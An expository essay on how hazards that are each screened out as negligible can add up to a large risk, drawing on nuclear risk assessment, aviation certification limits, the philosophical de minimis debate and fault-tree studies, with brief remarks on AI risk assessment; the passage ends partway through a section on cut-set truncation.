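# Cumulative risk from hazards that were each screened out as too small

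## How screening works and how small omissions add up

In safety engineering, assessors use screening to decide which possible accidents to study in detail. They usually compare each accident's estimated frequency or risk with a cutoff and drop whatever falls below it. The combined risk of the dropped accidents can be large even when each one's risk is tiny. Nuclear regulators have written rules about this problem for decades. AI developers now face a version of it because they tend to judge their models' risks one category at a time.

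### Why assessors leave things out

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a model of the accidents that a facility could have. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reduce it to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Analysts answer the first question with a list of scenarios. Each scenario starts with an initiating event, a disturbance to normal operation such as a loss of cooling water. It continues through the successes and failures of equipment and operators that follow, and ends in an outcome.

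That list can always be extended. A pipe can break at any size and in many places, each pump may start or fail to start, and an operator may notice the problem after two minutes or after twenty. According to Siu and colleagues, a typical reactor model contains thousands or even millions of sequences that can lead to a damaged core. Even these sequences are coarse, since each one groups together possibilities that differ in timing and in exactly how components behave.

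Assessors screen hazards because they cannot practicably model every possible initiating event, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Examination of Approaches for Screening External Hazards for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), a survey of practice in several countries. They concentrate on events frequent enough and harmful enough to justify more protection. Some hazards can be dismissed without a numerical estimate. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), another NRC guide, gives the example of an avalanche in the middle of the desert. For most others, assessors need a cutoff. There are several kinds of official criteria, and some are based on severity as well as frequency.

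### Frequencies, probabilities and the standard measures

A frequency is an average number of events per unit of time, usually a year. A probability is a number between 0 and 1 attached to a stated period or a single trial. People confuse the two often enough that the NRC included a cross-reference in its 2013 glossary of risk terms to remind readers that they differ. If a plant loses its outside power supply with a frequency of 0.05 a year, the average gap between losses is 20 years, though individual gaps vary. For events that occur at random at a constant rate λ, the probability of at least one within a time t is 1 − exp(−λt). When λt is below about 0.1, this probability is close to λt, so engineers working with rare accidents can use the two words interchangeably with little error.

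Assessors write small frequencies as powers of ten, so 10⁻⁶ a year means one event per million years on average. Reactor studies mostly report two frequencies. Core damage frequency (CDF) is the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that damage the fuel badly enough to threaten public health if radioactive material escapes. Large early release frequency (LERF) is the expected number of large radioactive releases per reactor-year that occur before people nearby can be protected. The conditional core damage probability (CCDP) is the probability of core damage once a particular initiating event has occurred. Multiplying it by the event's frequency gives the event's contribution to CDF. For example, a loss of outside power with a frequency of 0.05 a year and a CCDP of 10⁻⁴ contributes 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year.

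The total CDF is the sum of all such contributions. Siu and colleagues show why adding them is correct by treating each accident sequence as a random process with its own constant rate, with core damage occurring when the first sequence does. For three sequences with rates λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃, the probability of core damage by time t is 1 − exp(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃)t), the same as for a single process with the summed rate. Leaving a sequence out of the model therefore lowers the calculated CDF by that sequence's whole frequency, however the analyst justified the omission.

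### Many omissions under one cutoff

If assessors drop N scenarios, each with a frequency below a cutoff e, the dropped frequencies add up to less than N × e. The cutoff alone guarantees no tighter bound, and because it applies to each scenario separately, it doesn't limit N.

Suppose a hypothetical plant has 200 scenarios, each with a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, and its assessors screen out anything below 10⁻⁶ a year. They would screen out all 200, which together add up to 10⁻⁴ a year. Siu and colleagues derive from older plant studies a core damage rate of roughly 10⁻² a year for a fleet of 100 US reactors, or 10⁻⁴ per reactor. The assessors would therefore have left out about as much risk as those studies found in an average reactor.

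The example puts all 200 scenarios close to the cutoff, but real frequencies spread over many orders of magnitude. If the 200 were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶, they would average about 7 × 10⁻⁸ and total about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, roughly a fourteenth of N × e. N × e is therefore an upper bound, and finding how far below it a real assessment lies requires measurement.

Toxicologists and food regulators faced the same problem with *de minimis* risk, meaning risk too small to bother with. The 1986 National Academies chapter *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* separates two ways in which small exposures can accumulate. One pesticide may reach a person through water, air and several foods, but one or two of these routes will probably dominate, so the total is unlikely to be more than a few times the largest single exposure. The chapter describes the number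 of different substances as a far greater concern. Hundreds of chemicals in drinking water might each pose a cancer risk below 10⁻⁷ a year, and a regulator who examined them one at a time would pass them all.

Mumpower (1986), in *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management*, thought that such cutoffs do good, or at least no harm, in most cases. But the risk people end up bearing can differ greatly from the threshold a regulator announces, so he wanted regulators to judge a cutoff by all the risks it lets through over time, taken together, rather than by how reasonable any single exemption looks.

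### One hazard cut into pieces

Even a single hazard can be screened out if it is split into enough scenarios. A hypothetical hazard at 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year is five times the cutoff of 10⁻⁶, so it stays in the assessment. If an analyst instead describes it as ten scenarios, each at 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, all ten fall below the cutoff and are screened out, although the hazard is the same.

Analysts can divide a risk into pieces small enough to screen out without meaning to cheat. They have good reasons to divide, because a small pipe break and a large one make different demands on the cooling systems, and lumping them together would hide that. But whether a sequence passes the test depends on how finely the analyst chooses to divide it. Drouin and colleagues want a limit on the combined value of dropped sequences because an analyst could otherwise separate a sequence into smaller ones that pass. They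 also say that where a model has left out a range of pipe breaks, a bounding estimate has to use the total frequency for the whole missing range.

A risk can be divided until every part falls below any given cutoff. Even a certain death can be described as a very long list of improbable ways of dying. Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, conclude that such thresholds have no place in a theory of how people ought to decide. They argue that using a threshold will either mean ignoring what nobody should ignore, such as a person's sure death, or be impossible for ordinary people with limited information and reasoning ability. Their argument seems right for thresholds as a principle of rational choice, but it is less damaging to a cutoff that engineers use to save effort, provided that somebody checks the total afterwards.

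### The chance that at least one happens

For many hazards, and for most categories of AI risk, assessors have no yearly frequencies, so they estimate the probability that a given kind of harm occurs at all over some period. These probabilities cannot simply be added to get the overall risk, because the sum can exceed 1. However, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at least as large as the largest of their separate probabilities and at most their sum.

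The chance that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. This upper limit, called the union bound, holds whether or not the events are independent. The sum counts the probability of each possible future once for every bad event in it, so it can be too high but never too low.

If 50 categories of harm each have a 0.1% chance of occurring, their chances sum to 5%. The chance that at least one occurs falls further below 5% the more the harms tend to occur together.

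| How the 50 events are related | Chance of at least one | Expected number of events |
|---|---|---|
| All happen together or none does | 0.1% | 0.05 |
| Independent of one another | about 4.9% | 0.05 |
| No two can ever happen together | 5% | 0.05 |

If 50 hazard categories are independent and each has a 0.1% probability, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%. Adding the probabilities gives 5%, which is close because the total is small. With 2,000 such categories, the sum would be a meaningless 200%, while the actual chance would be about 86%.

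The expected number of events, shown in the last column, equals the sum of the individual probabilities in every row, however the harms depend on one another. When all 50 harms share a single trigger, the chance of any harm is one-fiftieth of the sum, but if the trigger occurs, all 50 happen together. So when the categories are correlated, the sum exaggerates the chance of any harm but not the amount of harm to expect.

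### When the sum misleads

Adding the frequencies of screened-out hazards overstates the total when the same accident is listed twice. For example, one analyst may list an earthquake that cuts the power, and another may list a loss of power with earthquakes among its causes. The sum then counts power losses caused by earthquakes twice.

Cautious estimates also inflate the total risk from screened-out hazards. According to Siu and colleagues, analysts usually start with deliberately pessimistic assumptions and use more realistic ones only for the scenarios that still look important. Scenarios that fall below the cutoff on the pessimistic pass are dropped, and usually nobody goes back to estimate them realistically. Most of their combined estimated risk may therefore be exaggeration. Drouin and colleagues add that such estimates can mask which contributors matter, so they are a poor basis for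 ranking risks even when they are good enough to show that a risk is small.

The estimated total risk from screened-out hazards depends on which number is added up for each one. Siu and colleagues give an example of an uncertain frequency whose 5th percentile is 10⁻⁶ a year and whose 95th is 10⁻⁴. Its median is 10⁻⁵, but the long upper tail pulls its mean up to 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. Suppose assessors drop ten items, each with a frequency a hundredth of that. Adding the means gives 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ a year, and only the means add up to the mean of the total. Adding the 95th percentiles gives 10⁻⁵, nearly four times too much. Adding the medians, which an assessor's "best guesses" may be, gives 10⁻⁶ and misses almost two thirds of the mean total.

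Adding can also give a total that is far too low, usually because the individual estimates left out a shared cause. The NRC defines a common-cause failure as the failure of two or more structures, systems or components from a single shared cause. Suppose the plant that loses outside power 0.05 times a year then has two backup generators standing between it and core damage, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If their failures are independent, both fail with a probability of one in a million, and the scenario's frequency is 5 × 10⁻⁸ a year, well under a cutoff of 10⁻⁶. If a botched maintenance procedure disables both generators on 1 occasion in 10,000, the frequency rises to about 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year, a hundred times higher and above the cutoff. The union bound still holds for correct probabilities, but the analyst who assumed independence used a wrong one.

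Drouin and colleagues warn that failures considered in screening can share a cause. An earthquake can break all the components of one type at once, and several human errors in one sequence may have a common source, such as an operator falling ill. They therefore relay a suggestion that analysts should not put the joint probability of such errors below 10⁻⁵ without a detailed study of how the errors depend on each other. The same problem arises when one flaw in an AI model could cause harm in several ways.

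Some harms also make each other worse. Whether a release counts as a large early release depends on whether people can take protective action in time, so a flood that closes the roads can trap most residents at home during a release they would otherwise have escaped. If an assessor screens out the flood because it wouldn't harm the reactor, and the slow release because people would have left, the assessment omits the risk of both happening together.

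### What assessors dropped and what they never had

This arithmetic covers only scenarios that somebody identified and estimated. A PRA can also omit scenarios for other reasons. Siu and colleagues distinguish scenarios that analysts exclude as unimportant to the decision at hand from those that are missing because nobody knew enough when the model was built. Drouin and colleagues also describe an intermediate category of risks that analysts know about but have not modelled, perhaps because no accepted method exists or because a plant has never had an earthquake study.

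Some large risks have fallen into that middle ground. The first comprehensive reactor PRA, which the NRC finished in 1975, included only a cursory analysis of that year's fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and detailed fire models came later. Around 1990, a French study showed that core damage during low-power operation and shutdown could, under some conditions, be about as frequent as at full power. American analysts then began detailed studies of these operating states, which the NRC's main risk study of the time had not covered.

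A limit on the combined risk of screened-out scenarios would not have caught either gap, because it covers only scenarios whose risk has been estimated. For a known omission, assessors can at least make a pessimistic estimate and add it to the total. For unknown omissions, Drouin and colleagues rely on other protections, such as safety margins. A small total is therefore good evidence that the scenarios assessors dropped add little risk, but almost no evidence that they thought of every scenario that matters.

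### Three remedies

Regulators have tried to stop small omissions from adding up by capping the combined risk of the omitted hazards, controlling how hazards are divided up for screening, and tying the screening cutoff to the total risk.

A cap on the sum limits the combined risk of everything screened out. If the invented plant had a cap of 10⁻⁵ a year, its assessors could drop at most 20 of the 200 scenarios and would have to bring back the other 180, or show that their true frequencies were lower. A cap also requires a defensible figure for every item discarded, which reduces the effort that screening saves.

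Controlling the partition means restricting how finely analysts may divide events before they apply the cutoff. This solves the problem of the hazard split into ten, because the analyst would have to test the whole 5 × 10⁻⁶ at once, but it doesn't help when 200 hazards really are separate.

A fixed cutoff can be small compared with one plant's total risk and large compared with another's. Among the US reactors that Siu and colleagues reviewed, LERF estimates ran from about 8 × 10⁻⁸ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ a year. A release scenario just under 10⁻⁶ a year would be about 3% of the highest estimate but more than twelve times the lowest. Setting the cutoff as a percentage of the plant's own calculated risk avoids this problem, but it doesn't limit how many scenarios can be dropped. If 200 scenarios were dropped, each at half a percent of the calculated total, the omitted risk would equal that total.

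## Limits on single accidents and the question of how finely to divide them, 1967 to 1988

### A limit line for reactor accidents

A single frequency cutoff is the same for a minor leak and a disaster. In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a safety specialist at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, proposed a limit that depended on the size of the accident, for use in choosing reactor sites. He drew a line on a chart of accident frequency against the amount of radioactive iodine released. The line fell as the releases grew, and each accident, plotted as a point, had to lie under it, so a larger release had to be rarer.

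Beattie (1975), in *Rationale of Reactor Site Selection for Public Safety*, assumed that a reactor could conform to Farmer's line and calculated the highest risk that any member of the public would then face. A limit on single accidents isn't enough for such a calculation, which also requires knowing or assuming how many accidents lie under the line and how close they are to it.

A hypothetical limit line permits an accident that releases 1,000 curies (a unit of radioactivity) 10⁻⁴ times a year, one that releases 10,000 curies a tenth as often, and one that releases 100 curies ten times as often. A pipe break that releases 1,000 curies with a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year is at five times the limit. If the analyst lists breaks in ten sections of the pipe separately, each has a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, half the limit, and all ten pass.

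The analyst can also divide the break by size. Releases vary continuously, so an entry marked "1,000 curies" covers a range, perhaps from 500 to 2,000. Halving the width of each range about halves the probability assigned to it, so with narrow enough ranges, every point drops below any limit line. A limit line therefore doesn't determine how much risk a plant may pose unless someone also sets the width of the ranges.

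The effect is large even without any attempt to cheat. Suppose three plants all comply with the invented line because each of their possible accidents falls exactly on it. The first has one accident at 1,000 curies, another at 10,000, another at 100,000 and so on. Its releases of 1,000 curies or more have a total frequency only 1.1 times what the line permits for a single accident of 1,000 curies. The second has ten accidents in every tenfold range of release, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and its total is 4.9 times the limit. The third has a hundred in each range, and its total is 44 times the limit.

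### Adding up from the worst accident

The solution is to compare total frequencies with the line. For each size of release, the analyst adds up the frequencies of all accidents at least that large and plots the sum. The best-known early curves of this type came from the NRC's 1975 reactor study. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) explain how to build them. The analyst lists the scenarios in order of increasing damage, then keeps a running total of their frequencies, starting with the worst scenario at the bottom and working up.

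Suppose the plant with the broken pipe could also have a 100-curie accident, with a frequency of 6 × 10⁻⁴ a year, and a 10,000-curie accident, with a frequency of 4 × 10⁻⁶ a year.

| Release (curies) | Invented limit, per year | Most frequent single accident, with the pipe break in ten parts | Total for releases this large or larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻³ | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
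| 10,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |

Every accident passes on its own, but the totals exceed the limit at 100 and 1,000 curies. They would exceed it by the same amounts whether the analyst entered the pipe break as one accident or divided it into a thousand. The total at 100 curies exceeds the limit because it also includes the larger releases, which a test of single accidents would not count at that level.

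Cumulative curves still depend a little on how the analyst groups accidents. If half the breaks in a category release 100 curies and half release 1,900, an analyst who plots them all at the average of 1,000 shows no releases above 1,000, although half exceed it. Plotting each category at its largest release avoids this error but exaggerates the smaller releases. A more serious problem for screening is that the curve omits every scenario the analyst dropped beforehand.

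### Kaplan and Garrick's extra category

Kaplan and Garrick wanted a definition of risk as well as a way to draw it. Theirs starts from the three questions that NRC staff still use. Each answer is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), in which sᵢ describes a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ measures the damage. The risk is the complete set of these triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

"On the Quantitative Definition of Risk" (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) rejected the common definition of risk as probability times consequence, because it can give a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance the same value. Each scenario sᵢ in the paper is really a category, and the categories should not overlap. "Pipe break", for example, covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage, so the stepped curve plotted from these categories approximates a smooth one.

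A critic of the 1975 study could object that the real list of scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite, so no amount of care would make the result trustworthy. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the premise but replied that an analysis of any alternative to reactors would also be incomplete, so incompleteness can't by itself favour one choice over another. That is right, but some analyses may be more incomplete than others, because people have usually seen more of the ways in which an old technology fails than of the ways in which a new one might.

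Kaplan and Garrick's answer was to add a category, sₙ₊₁, containing every scenario not already on the list. This makes the list logically complete and replaces a vague worry about omissions with a number to estimate. Taken literally, the definition also covers scenarios that the analyst identified and then screened out. Their combined frequency would be a minimum for the category's frequency, and an analyst who followed the scheme strictly could not drop them without writing down that sum. Kaplan and Garrick, however, discussed the category mainly as an allowance for scenarios nobody had thought of.

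They proposed estimating it with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability from evidence. The analyst begins with a prior, which is a set of plausible frequencies, each with a probability, and then adjusts those probabilities according to how well each frequency predicts the record. The record for the extra category contains no events, because any that had happened would already have been added to the list.

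A clean record over 1,000 reactor-years is weak evidence about the low frequencies that matter most. It practically rules out a constant frequency of 10⁻² a year, which would give about a 1 in 22,000 chance of such a record. But the chance is 90% at 10⁻⁴ a year and 99.9% at 10⁻⁶, so the record barely distinguishes these two frequencies, and the analyst's estimate in that range comes almost entirely from the prior.

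The count is also uninformative if analysts move every surprise onto the list once it has happened, because the extra category then always shows zero events, however often surprises occur. The number of accidents that analysts had to add to the list would be better evidence. Three such additions in 1,000 reactor-years would suggest that new kinds of accident occur at about 3 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, though some that have not yet happened may be rarer.

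### Aviation starts from a total

When British aviation regulators were certifying Concorde in the 1960s, they first decided how much risk to allow from all dangerous system failures together and only later divided it up. The history is in an appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance on the safety of aircraft systems under section 25.1309 of its regulations.

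According to the FAA, the British took the probability of a severe accident to be about 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. They roughly estimated that a tenth of these accidents came from the design of aircraft systems, and reasoned that a new aircraft should do no worse:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

The Concorde standard applied this figure to the cumulative probability of all catastrophic failure conditions. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft that one or more failures or errors cause or contribute to, given the phase of flight, the weather and other outside events. It is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The standard gave no separate figure for each condition, but it did not allow any single failure, however improbable, to cause a catastrophic one.

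A test of the total meant analysing every hazard and adding up the results, which the regulators found onerous and rather impractical. So in the general British requirements that followed, they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions arising from its systems and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

An engineer could now check one condition without knowing anything about the other 99. The FAA adopted this approach in its first guidance on the subject, in 1982, and kept it in *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988).

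The International Federation of Airworthiness gives a different starting point. In its account, system failures caused about four accidents per 10 million hours, and regulators chose one per 10 million as an improvement. In both accounts, regulators then divided this target of 10⁻⁷ per hour by 100, but in the FAA's the target matched the rate that aircraft were already thought to achieve.

### When the count is wrong

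The 10⁻⁹ limit keeps the total within the original target of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour only if an aircraft has no more than about 100 catastrophic conditions. With 200 conditions, each exactly at the limit, the total is 2 × 10⁻⁷, twice the target. With 1,000, it is 10⁻⁶, equal to the accident rate from all causes that the British started from. An aircraft with 400 conditions would need a limit of 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each to keep the total at 10⁻⁷.

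The limit is also loose. The FAA asks for a probability "on the order of" 10⁻⁹ or less, and says a calculated value up to three times that could qualify. A hundred conditions at 3 × 10⁻⁹ would add up to 3 × 10⁻⁷, three times the original target.

These are upper bounds, since many conditions will be far below the limit. The equal shares can even be too strict. If 99 conditions each had a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and one had 10⁻⁸, that one would exceed its limit by a factor of ten, although the total would be only about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, roughly a ninth of the target.

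The wording of the standard makes it easy to overlook how much risk 100 such conditions can add up to. The FAA calls a condition "extremely improbable" if nobody expects it to occur during the entire operating life of all aircraft of that type. If 2,000 aircraft each fly 50,000 hours, the fleet flies 10⁸ hours. A condition with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would then occur 0.1 times on average, which fits the description. A hundred such conditions would together cause an average of ten catastrophic accidents.

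How engineers divide failures also matters. The easiest way to exploit this would be to split a catastrophic condition into its causes, but the FAA's guidance prevents that by having engineers add up the probabilities of all the combinations of failures that lead to the condition. In one worked example, seven combinations lead to one catastrophic condition. The most likely has a probability of 10⁻⁹ on a 2.5-hour flight, and all seven add up to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹, or 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, which the engineer compares with the limit. Splitting the condition itself, for instance by phase of flight, could still give each part its own allowance of 10⁻⁹.

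The 1988 guidance was more permissive. It told engineers to assume further failures after the first one on a flight, unless the combination was extremely improbable. Taken alone, that sentence allowed them to discard combinations one at a time. An aircraft with 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs of failures, and if each had a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, together they could add up to about 5 × 10⁻⁴. The actual total would be far lower, and most pairs would do no serious harm, but testing each pair separately can't show that. The corresponding sentence in the 2024 guidance has no exemption for extremely improbable combinations.

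The FAA no longer justifies its probability figures by assuming that an aircraft has about 100 catastrophic conditions. It says the figures aren't accident-rate goals, and that it has kept them because aircraft designed under the whole approach have been acceptably safe in service. That approach also requires designers to add backups, keep them separate and look for causes that could disable several at once. Even a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ isn't enough if experience indicates that the condition can happen. The service record is good evidence that these measures work together, but much weaker evidence that aircraft have about 100 catastrophic conditions or that 10⁻⁹ would suit a machine with many more.

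Britain's Military Aviation Authority has kept a limit on the total probability of losing an aircraft to a technical fault. Issue 6 of its *Design Safety Target Criteria* sets this limit at 10⁻⁶ per flying hour. The limit is ten times the civil figure for systems, but it also covers the aircraft's structure and stores, and it requires no assumption about how many ways an aircraft could be lost.

### What the 2024 rule changed

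In August 2024 the FAA revised the regulation. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) requires that each catastrophic failure condition be extremely improbable and not result from a single failure. The older wording, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, already required any condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to be extremely improbable. Engineers therefore still test one condition at a time, and the FAA's objectives for catastrophic conditions still don't limit the sum of their probabilities.

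Most of the new requirements concern latent failures, which nobody detects when they occur. A backup that failed weeks ago leaves the aircraft one further failure from disaster, yet the average risk over all flights may look very low. In the most likely combination in the FAA's worked example, the latent failure is present on 4 flights in 1,000, and the second failure has a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight. Multiplying the two gives a reassuring 10⁻⁹, but the risk is 250 times higher on flights with the failed backup. The average understates the risk on those flights because it combines them with flights where the backup works, which is the opposite of dividing too finely.

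The rule now requires designers to eliminate significant latent failures where practical and otherwise to shorten the time they can go unnoticed. It also sets numerical limits for catastrophes that need only two failures, where either could stay hidden for more than one flight. Once the hidden failure is present, the remaining risk of catastrophe must be about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less. The combined probability of the hidden failures must be at most 1 in 1,000. The worked example meets the 10⁻⁹ guideline but exceeds the 1 in 1,000 limit.

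Manufacturers and regulators argued over which failure probabilities to add up. Boeing suggested testing the probability of "the latent failure" against the 1 in 1,000 limit. The FAA preferred the European rule, which counts the combined probability of all the latent failures. In the limit on the remaining risk, it also replaced "all subsequent single failures" with "all subsequent active failures" so that designers would have to account for all of them. These changes prevent designers from dividing the risk within a condition, but they don't limit how many conditions an aircraft may have.

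The FAA originally proposed applying the 1 in 1,000 limit to all significant latent failures. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the limit would apply even to a failure that was dangerous only in combination with several others. The FAA moved the general limit into its guidance as one possible way to comply.

### The same problem in philosophy

The *de minimis* principle allows people to ignore risks below some threshold. Philosophers who reject it argue that whether a risk falls below the threshold depends on what people count as one outcome and what they count as several.

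Suppose a machine is certain to kill its user within two seconds, at a random moment, and the principle allows the user to ignore any outcome with a probability below one in a million. Dividing the time into seconds gives two possible outcomes, each with a probability of one half, and the user may ignore neither. Dividing it into microseconds gives two million possible outcomes, each with a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the user may ignore all of them.

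In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) restated their 2020 argument as a choice. The principle has to apply either locally, to each small risk separately, or globally, to small risks together, and both options have problems. The machine example shows what can go wrong when people test risks separately. Testing them together is difficult because ordinary people have limited information and reasoning ability.

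The most natural reply is to apply the threshold to the combined probability of all the ways a given harm could happen. This works for the machine, because the probability that its user dies at some moment is 1. It also works for the ten pipe breaks, as long as they all lead to the same release.

A threshold on the probability of a given harm still depends on what counts as one harm. If a gambler could lose any whole number of pounds from 1 to 2 million with equal probability, each exact loss is a different harm and falls below the threshold. The gambler would have to consider the probability of losing at least a certain amount, which is what the cumulative curve shows. But that requires ranking harms from better to worse, and many harms have no agreed ranking. For two kinds of damage, such as deaths and lost property, Kaplan and Garrick replaced the curve with a surface showing the probability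 that both exceed stated amounts. If many unlike harms never occur together, such a surface could be low everywhere even when the chance of at least one of them occurring is high.

A person who applies the union test separately to each decision can still accumulate a large risk. Someone who accepts a 5 × 10⁻⁷ chance of death every day passes the test every time, but over 50 years the chance of dying this way is about 0.9%. Extending the union to a whole lifetime accounts for this accumulated risk, but then whether today's risk is negligible depends on thousands of other choices, most of which the person hasn't made yet.

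Like a cap on the sum, the union test requires a figure for every small risk, so it saves little effort. But when a harm has a long enough record, its total risk can be estimated directly. An airline, for example, can estimate its total accident rate from past flights without listing every way to crash. This approach works best for familiar harms and worst for new technologies, where the total has to be estimated from a list of possible accidents.

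The philosopher Martin Smith based the threshold on abnormality instead of improbability. He would treat the risk of a fatal car accident as *de minimis* in an everyday decision because such an accident is abnormal. He ignores states of the world beyond a certain level of abnormality and weighs the rest by their ordinary probabilities. Splitting an event no longer makes it ignorable, because the whole is exactly as abnormal as its most normal part. Death is equally normal at every microsecond when the machine might kill, so all of these possibilities must be counted.

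Smith's proposal solves the problem of division but not accumulation. Suppose 2,000 independent parts each have a 0.1% chance of failing, so that the chance of at least one failure is 86%, and suppose any single failure is abnormal enough to ignore. "At least one part fails" is at least as abnormal as the most normal single failure, so the whole 86% chance is ignored too. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, reject Smith's theory with three arguments of their own, which focus on its reliance on the *de minimis* principle.

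Terje Aven and a co-author, Seif, defended the principle as a useful way to handle risk in practice. In 2022, Stefánsson and Lundgren considered a threshold for knowledge as a remedy, which would at least stop people from ignoring a risk based on a guess. It wouldn't help the user of the machine, who knows the exact probability for every microsecond.

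## Measuring what gets left out: fault-tree experiments and truncation studies, 1978 to the present

The number of dropped scenarios multiplied by the cutoff gives the most risk that screening could have left out. Researchers have tried to measure the actual amount in two ways. Psychologists removed parts of a diagram of causes to see whether people would allow for what was missing. Engineers put discarded items back into computer models and recalculated the total risk.

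### A car that won't start

A fault tree is a diagram that begins with a failure and branches into its possible causes, then into the causes of those causes. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how people judge a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had seven main branches: the battery charge, the starting system, the ignition system, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism or mischief, and "all other problems". The last branch had the same purpose as the extra category that Kaplan and Garrick later added to their list of scenarios.

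One group of experienced mechanics saw the full fault tree, imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start, and estimated how many belonged to each branch. A second group did the same with a tree that lacked three of the branches. The missing causes still stop cars from starting, so the second group should have counted those cases under "all other problems".

Suppose the first group had assigned 40 cases to those three branches and 5 to "all other problems". A second group with the same beliefs about cars should have put 45 cases under "all other problems". If it put only 15 there, it would have included only 10 of the 40 cases from the removed branches and spread the other 30 over the branches it could still see.

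Fischhoff and colleagues found that both students and mechanics were insensitive to branches missing from a fault tree. Later researchers found the same error and named it the pruning bias. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a comparison of experts and laymen, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but even they didn't adjust fully for the omitted branches.

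There are several possible reasons for the bias. People may struggle to think of causes without a prompt. They may be unsure how to classify a cause, since a corroded battery cable could count as a battery problem or a starting problem. Or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested these explanations by varying how credible the tree's cover story was and by having people list causes and sort them into categories. They concluded that difficulty thinking of causes was a broad threat to such estimates, and that ambiguous categories could make it worse. If so, a reviewer would do better to write down possible causes before reading the analyst's list than to start with the list and look for gaps.

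The fault-tree experiments give a reason to distrust an expert's guess at the size of the unlisted remainder, and to doubt that a reader will notice what is missing. They don't measure how much risk a real probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) omits. The participants were dividing up 100 failures that had already happened, so any case they failed to put under "all other problems" made another branch look more important. A PRA has no such fixed total, so if an analyst leaves out a branch, the calculated frequency of the accident falls.

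### A hazard described in parts

Fischhoff and colleagues also tried splitting a branch instead of removing it, and found that people judged it more important when they saw it as two branches. In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler described a general pattern, known as the unpacking effect, in which people judge a category more likely when they see it described in parts than as a whole. "Death in a car crash, a fall, a fire or some other accident" brings to mind possibilities that "accidental death" does not.

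The unpacking effect can counteract the problem of splitting a hazard, but only if somebody adds up the parts. In the earlier example, an analyst describes a hazard at 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year as ten scenarios, each with a true frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁷. If the detailed descriptions lead the analyst to estimate 8 × 10⁻⁷ for each scenario, the estimates add up to 8 × 10⁻⁶, which is 60% too high, and the hazard stays in the assessment.

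If the analyst instead compares each part with a cutoff of 10⁻⁶, all ten are still screened out, along with their exaggerated estimates. The analyst would keep a part only after overestimating it by a factor of two. The experiments also concerned familiar failures, such as a car that won't start, and the effect may be larger or smaller for events that happen once in a million years.

### How a computer model discards combinations

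Reactor analysts use fault trees too, but theirs are far too large for anyone to judge by eye. Software searches each tree for cut sets, which the *CSA Tutorial* (2026) from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) defines as combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the failure at the top of the tree. A cut set is minimal if removing any one event from it would leave too few to cause that failure.

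Suppose a cooling system has two pumps, either of which can do the job alone, and one power supply that feeds both. Its minimal cut sets are the power supply by itself and the two pumps together. Losing the power supply and one pump would also stop the cooling, but that combination isn't minimal because losing the power supply is enough.

The software calculates a frequency for each cut set, as for any accident sequence, and adds them up to estimate CDF. Real models have too many combinations to do this practically without a shortcut. *A Truncation Methodology for Evaluating Large Fault Trees* (Modarres and Dezfuli, 1984) described trees with more than 1,000 basic events, for which analysts usually neglected some of the minimal cut sets.

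Truncation is a shortcut in which the analyst sets a frequency limit and the software discards every cut set below it. As with any cutoff applied item by item, the discarded cut sets can add up to a significant risk even though each one is small.

Lowering the limit brings in more cut sets because there are many more ways to combine several failures than one or two. A system with 100 components has 4,950 possible pairs of failures and 161,700 possible triples. If each component fails with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the failures are independent, a given triple is a thousand times less likely than a given pair, but there are about 33 times as many triples. Only some of these combinations would cause an accident, but the number of those also tends to grow as more failures are combined.

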